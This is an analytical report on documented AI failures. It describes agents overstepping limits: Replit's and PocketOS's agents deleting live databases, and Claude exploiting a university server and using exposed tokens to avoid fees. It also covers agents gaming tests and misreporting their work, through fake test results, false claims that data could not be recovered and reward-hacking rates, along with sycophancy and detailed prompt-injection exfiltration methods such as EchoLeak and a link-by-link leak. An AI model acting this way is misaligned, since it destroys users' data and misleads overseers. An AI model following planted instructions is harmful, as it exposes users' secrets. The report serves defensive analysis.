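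But an agent asks only when it recognises its uncertainty. The agent that proposed deleting a colleague's files had assumed the task included them. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The company could test this by counting how many of the actions auto mode blocks are based on guesses that Claude could have checked by asking.

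## What do agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them?

Agents also do damage in ordinary work, when the user means well and nobody is trying to trick the system. Sometimes an agent overreaches, knowingly going beyond what its user asked for or allowed. Other times it makes a mistake, such as misjudging which system a command will affect. Outsiders often can't tell overreach from a mistake because they see only the result.

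The recorded failures fall into four main types, though one incident can involve several.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Destroying data | A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, along with its backups |
| Working around a restriction | Claude took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee |
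| Acting on a real system by mistake | Claude invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police |
| Reporting work that was not done | A coding agent made by the company Replit produced fake test results |

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of how common each type is among complaints. The site gathered 3,607 reports from programmers' sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and had a language model label them. The model labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorised access. It rated 79% as causing no real damage or only a recoverable loss, and 121 reports (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they probably understate false claims of finished work, since a user notices a missing database much sooner than a test that never ran. Such claims do turn up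 when someone reads the record of what the agent did, as in the 25 incidents combining overreach and deception in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a group that tests AI agents.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the code. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, and both ran on Replit. After nine days of work he told the agent to "freeze" the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reprints a news report. When he came back, the agent had erased the database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

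The agent could do this because it had access to the live database while developing the app. The freeze also seems to have been only an instruction, with nothing in Replit's software to enforce it. An operator who needs a freeze to hold has to remove the agent's write access, as the Australian guidance on narrow permissions would suggest.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reported Lemkin's post that the rollback had worked after all, while Fortune (2025) wrote that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because a less persistent user would have believed it and given up on the data.

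Lemkin also complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit did not dispute the deletion. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Masad also said there had been backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

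Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a development database could not delete a live one. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes all concern what the agent can reach and don't depend on it following instructions more reliably.

Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. Such answers are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

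### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's live data the day before. The agent was Cursor's, running on Claude Opus 4.6. His account and those of the AI Incident Database and bubbles.town, a site that shares blog posts, give this sequence:

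1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do that it needed an access token. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
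4. Railway's system let the same token delete any volume, including live ones. The agent sent a one-line command, and Railway executed it without asking for confirmation or checking which environment it affected.
5. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups, and the newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway later said it had recovered the data, and it added a delay before deletions take effect.

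A token with narrower permissions, a confirmation step or a recent backup stored elsewhere would each have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Railway's design looks like the weakest point, since a customer would not expect a token made for managing domains to be able to erase a database. PocketOS also contributed by leaving the token where the agent could read it and going three months without a separate backup.

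None of this explains why the agent went looking for a token. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. We have only the agent's word for its reasons, though not for the command or its effects.

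### Was Kiro to blame for Amazon's outage?

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. In a reply published by The Standard, AWS called the event brief and blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI".

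Amazon then published a longer rebuttal, saying that the outage affected a single service, which helps customers see what they are spending, and that the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage was "entirely false". The disruption was confined to one region in mainland China, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. Amazon said the cause was that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. By default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Since then AWS has required a second person to review access to live systems.

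The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Broad permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources described how it used them. Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, AI or not. Any tool with those permissions could delete the environment, but a conventional one would do so only when a person or a script told it to, whereas Kiro reportedly chose deletion as its way of making a change. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Without the agent's logs, outsiders can't tell how reasonable the choice looked at the time.

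### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a set of cases from its own evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
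- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that Claude uses to load web pages.

In the server case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and couldn't reach a tool it needed, which was hosted by a university. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request. Claude used it to get the script's own source code, found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. In the dashboard case, it avoided a state agency's fee during a researcher's statistics project.

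Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the breaches it had reported earlier, which happened during cybersecurity tests. Some of the cases involved websites of federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

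The false murder tip got the most attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

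Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, because nobody had thought of tip forms. Anthropic said its view might change, but it thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That would make the tip a different kind of failure from the server case, where Claude kept looking for a way past an obstacle.

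Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October according to news reports, or 8 October according to Anthropic's own account. The Philadelphia Police Department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the department had not noticed the tip either, because its website had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

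The delay fits Anthropic's admission in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in a test, but that test was easy to pass because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

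### How often agents cheat in the same test

Individual cases don't show whether some models misbehave more than others, so testers have to compare many models on the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan did this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score or appears to finish a task without doing it as intended. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

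| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The other team was fictional, but the incident is otherwise close to what happened at PocketOS.

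The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5 the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain the ranking of models only a few points apart, but not the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It publishes the results for each model and test environment, so outsiders can at least examine the pattern.

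### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8% comes from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to offer the agent a way to cheat. Much real work offers none worth taking, so 8% is not the agent's rate of cheating on real work. If *q* is the share of real tasks that offer a tempting shortcut and *r* is the chance that the agent takes it, the agent cheats on roughly *qr* of its tasks. Suppose *r* is 8%. If one task in 200 offers a shortcut, the agent cheats on 0.04% of its tasks. If one in five does, the same model cheats on 1.6%, forty times as many. Nobody has published a good estimate of *q*.

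Small changes to the set-up also change the chance *r* a lot. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A company that runs many agents on a shared project could therefore see much more cheating than tests on single agents would predict.

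*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that in tests of destructive behaviour in Claude Code, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time and Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, 40–48%. Those tests started from text that the testers had written in the model's name, which can push a model towards an action it might not have begun by itself. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's actual work found far lower rates, but it covered other behaviours and counted single completions, so the gap does not show how much the tests exaggerate.

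Tests can also undercount cheating, even though testers know where the shortcut is and can check whether the agent took it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and describes the results as lower bounds. In real use nobody has marked the shortcuts in advance, so monitors probably miss a larger share. Test results are therefore most useful for choosing between models, and even then only for work that resembles the test.

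### Permissions, training or instructions?

People who study these failures usually blame careless permissions, training that rewards finishing a task by any means, or unclear instructions. The cases support all three explanations, but not equally.

| Case | Careless permissions | A push to finish the task | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, the agent could change the live database | Unclear | No, Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden changes |
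| PocketOS | Yes, a token for domains could delete data | Yes, the agent hit an obstacle and searched for a way past it | Probably not, if its rules did ban destructive actions |
| Kiro | Yes, by Amazon's own account | Unclear | Unclear |
| State dashboard | Partly, since the public page exposed a token | Yes | Unclear |
| False murder tip | No, anyone could use the form | Little sign of it | Yes |

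The worst losses occurred because agents had too much access. In all three cases of destruction, the agent had access that its task didn't require, and the companies responded mainly by restricting access. But permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, and explain little about why it tries. Restricting them also helps less when the agent works on the open internet. Anthropic didn't control the university's script or the state agency's token, and could only have limited which sites Claude could reach.

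Gray Swan's comparison is the best evidence that the model itself affects how often an agent cheats. Every model faced the same scenarios, yet cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Training is the most obvious possible explanation, because developers reward models for completing tasks, and an automatic check may reward a shortcut as readily as honest work. Anthropic has tested this link directly in an experiment in which models learned to cheat during training. But Gray Swan's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, since a weaker model may cheat more simply because it fails more often at doing the task honestly.

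Clearer instructions seem to help more when an agent is guessing at its limits than when it is cheating to pass a test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that agents proposed no unauthorised actions once the request stated its limits, which suggests that most of the earlier ones were honest guesses. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security exercises and audited 1,518 attempts. Without a ban, the models' cheating rate was 33.0%. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut it to 8.5%. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and for four models a ban increased cheating. Some of the cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

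An instruction about forms would probably have prevented the Philadelphia tip. Another instruction would have been much less likely to save Lemkin's database, since he had already told the agent several times to leave everything alone. Anthropic is changing its training in response to the October cases, but it acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. Most operators can't retrain the model they use, but they can restrict its access without knowing why it misbehaves. PocketOS would have kept its database if the token had worked only for domains, regardless of why the agent went looking for the token.

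## How do attackers exploit deployed AI systems?

An outsider can turn an AI system against the people who rely on it, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email that an assistant will read. A customer can also use a model to attack someone else, as when a hacker has a coding agent break into companies. These cases need different defences. Operators and users want to stop an outsider who hijacks their system. When the customer is the attacker, the defence must stop the person giving the instructions, and the victims may have no connection with the AI company.

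### Why planted text works

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, that stream contains the operator's instructions, the user's request and the emails themselves. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the parts different weight, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat an email only as material to summarise. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an email could contain an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address, and the assistant may follow it.

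Databases once had a similar problem, because they would run commands that attackers typed into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, since they process instructions and emails with the same mechanism. Developers can make injection less likely to succeed, but they can't rule it out.

An attacker can use injection to steal data when a system has access to private data, reads content in which the attacker can plant instructions, and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the theft fails if any of the three is missing.

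An email assistant needs all three to do its job. A way to send data out can be hard to recognise. An assistant that can only load web pages can still leak data, because the address it requests can contain a name or a password, and the site's owner can read that address in the server's log. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage even if it can't send data out.

### Two flaws that researchers found

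*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal data from a Copilot session by sending the victim an email. The victim didn't have to click anything. The attack got past several defences:

1. Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed the planted instruction.
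2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. The attack put the stolen data in the address of an image, which the victim's software loaded automatically.
4. A further rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

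Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and nobody has reported a real attack that used it.

The second flaw was in the tool that Claude's chat service uses to open web pages. Anthropic had designed the tool to prevent this kind of theft. Willison (2026) explains that Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. A planted instruction to add the user's secrets to an address and visit it would therefore fail, even if Claude tried to follow it.

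But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's details by choosing one of 26 links for each letter, so a ten-letter surname would take ten page loads. Claude never had to write an address itself. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would probably have noticed nothing.

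Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it opens. The change makes Claude less useful for browsing, which is presumably why Anthropic had allowed such links.

### Attacks with victims

Real attackers have also used AI tools that belonged to their victims. In August 2025 someone published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware looked for AI coding agents on each victim's computer and prompted them to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the victims' GitHub accounts to post the collected data publicly. Security researchers found more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in the stolen data. Because the malware could start the agents as if it were the user, the attackers didn't need to hide an instruction in a document.

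Prompt injection probably played a part in an attack on Cline, the maker of a coding agent, in February 2026. Cline used an AI system to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could put an instruction in the title of a report and use it to steal the tokens Cline used to publish its software. Days later, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's agent that also installed another agent, OpenClaw. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw was a legitimate product, so the attack did little harm compared with what the same access could have allowed.

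By far the largest theft involving a victim's own AI tool took place at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The attackers took about $6.3 billion. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) give the sequence from Binance's own investigation:

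1. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
2. In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download an "assignment" onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
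3. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and the other to a colleague who also worked on wallets.
4. The first of these held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used it from the colleague's computer to run the script that began the theft.

The first transfers took four minutes, but the attackers were still moving money almost four hours later. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets and promised to repay its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejected the accusation.

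### How much did Binance's AI tool matter?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a token with overly broad permissions. "None of it required a model," Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He thinks companies have worried about what attackers can do with AI and neglected what they can do with the AI tools companies already run. He called the hack the first large incident to raise that second risk publicly, though the Nx attack had done so on a smaller scale more than a year earlier.

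Landymore (2026) puts more of the blame on AI, but the headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates the role of vibe coding, which means having a model write software with little checking by a person. The break-in that led to the theft started with the job interview. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool when the malicious advertisement appeared, but the harmful download was Homebrew, which isn't an AI product, and Binance replaced that computer.

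The AI tool still mattered because it led the attackers from an engineer they had fooled to two people with access to the wallets. Neither Muncaster nor Reuters explains how. The attackers may have planted instructions for the tool to read, or given it orders from the second engineer's account. In the second case, the tool would have had more access than its user, a familiar failure with agents. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it considered the old controls too weak.

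Without the tool, the attackers would have needed another way to reach those two computers, and they might well have found one, since they had already spent months on the theft. The deployment token mattered at least as much, because control of the engineers' computers would have been far less useful without it. A better answer may come from Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, the three firms that Binance has hired to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

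### How well do the defences work?

Developers and operators use four main defences against prompt injection. They limit where a system can send data, train models to ignore planted instructions, run classifiers that look for such instructions, and ask the user to confirm risky steps.

Clever wording doesn't get past limits on where data can go, because the software blocks unknown addresses even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. Attackers get around these limits through exceptions, such as the approved Microsoft service in EchoLeak and the links that Claude's web tool could follow. Developers can close such a gap for good once they know about it, but they have to find it before an attacker does.

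Training and classifiers cover many more situations but work only some of the time. Anthropic has published several success rates for attacks on its models. The first two rows of the table come from its August 2025 tests of a Claude extension for the Chrome browser. The other rows come from a benchmark that Gray Swan developed and ran. Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

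| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Browser extension, no added defences | 23.6% |
| Browser extension, with added defences | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, attacker gets one attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, attacker gets 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, attacker gets 100 attempts | 63.0% |

These results are about a year old, and newer models may resist better, but repeated attempts will probably still raise an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower because the model resists some attacks consistently, but they still climb steeply. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

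Published attack success rates also depend on how hard the testers try. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In the original tests of most of these defences, the reported success rate was near zero. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence is effective unless the testers knew how it worked and could keep adjusting their attacks.

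Asking a person to confirm a risky step can stop an attack that has fooled the model, but the professional testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Confirmation also can't stop actions classed as too minor to need it, such as loading an image or a page, which is how data leaked in both EchoLeak and the web-tool flaw.

Because every defence has gaps, the safest design avoids combining all three parts of the trifecta in one task. For example, an agent that reads strangers' web pages could run without access to the user's files and pass only a short, fixed set of facts to an agent that has that access. In October 2025, Meta proposed a similar rule that an agent should have at most two of three risky abilities unless a person supervises it. Such limits make agents less convenient, and operators are likely to resist them in the products where they matter most, such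 as email assistants.

### Customers who use models to attack others

These defences don't help when the attacker is the customer. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then to extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to look for similar activity.

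In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80–90% of the work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions along the way.

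The attackers divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and contacting the authorities. It said little about what first raised suspicion, so outsiders can't tell whether it detected the campaign quickly or only after weeks. Anthropic could probably reconstruct the campaign only because it was able to compare many requests.

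Some outside experts doubted how new or how autonomous the campaign was. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could use to check whether they had been attacked too. He also noted that the attackers used common tools that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details. The company also corrected its claim that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, as the actual rate was often several per second.

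Others readily accepted Anthropic's account. *AI-Enabled Cyber Intrusions* (Ilan, Mukhi and colleagues, 2025), a note for company lawyers, said that AI had in some cases "become the attacker itself". The critics question the 80–90% figure and the campaign's importance more than whether it happened. Only Anthropic has the full logs. It had reason to make its model look powerful, but also reason not to advertise that spies were using it. If Anthropic had published technical traces, other companies could have tested at least part of its account.

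### More attacks, using familiar methods

A year later, the evidence that attackers use AI agents no longer comes from one company. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals built such frameworks to test their clients' defences. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that the most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

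The NCSC found that these attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and it said the frameworks' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents were, however, faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. An agent can find a password in an old file within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

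The NCSC did not give a count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. Three weeks earlier, officials were warning of a coming surge but had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses. The lack of novelty may not last. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

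Developers also cannot monitor many of these attackers. The NCSC linked the rise to cheap open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. When someone runs an open model on their own computers, no developer sees the traffic, and a reseller can mix one attacker's requests with those of many other customers. Victims therefore have to do more of the detection themselves. Current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to spot, but the NCSC warned that future ones could be built for stealth.

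## What goes wrong when the public talks to AI systems?

A chat assistant can cause harm even without an attacker or access to tools, if a user believes a false answer or takes encouragement from the assistant when a friend would have objected. Developers struggle to catch these failures because people often like the answers that harm them and may not notice the ones that are wrong.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

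In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, the model praised almost any idea a user proposed, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

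Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

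Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. None of the tests that could delay the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own specification for its models has a section against it, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025).

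The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. But the A/B test was a poor check on this update. Both the training and the testing relied partly on users' approval, so the test could miss the same problems that the training had missed.

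OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and fixed the model, but users had already followed advice from the faulty version.

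OpenAI then changed its release checks. It said it would:

- treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce small updates too, along with their known limitations.

The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns. OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions may be more valuable because it also covers problems nobody has written a test for. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps that promise, since a launch it calls off may leave no public trace.

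### Why Grok praised Hitler

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on his social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the software that gives Grok its instructions, saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

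xAI says it found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One line told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, in an engaging way. As a result, Grok matched the tone of hateful posts instead of refusing to join in.

This explains how Grok could echo extremists, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different instruction, which xAI had added over the preceding holiday weekend. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and it isn't among the lines that xAI blamed. The Decoder noted that xAI has published little about how it trains and controls Grok, so outsiders can't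 repeat the ablations to see which instruction mattered more.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok's replies. The company says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and credited X's users with helping it find faults quickly. It later removed the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt. In its first response, xAI also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Such a filter would have been most useful during those 16 hours, because it doesn't depend on finding the faulty instruction.

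xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and the company promised tighter control over changes and constant monitoring. Two months later its monitoring still took most of a day to stop a very obvious failure.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Anthropic had a much less obvious problem in early August 2025. Users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It began investigating in late August and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. The table is based on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

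| Bug | Began | Fix or reversal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A fault in choosing the next word | 25–26 August | 4 and 12 September | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and probably from some other models |

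The third bug emerged when Anthropic removed a workaround for an earlier problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how likely each possible token is. Anthropic's software did parts of this calculation with more precise numbers than other parts, so they could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a flaw in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong ones, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

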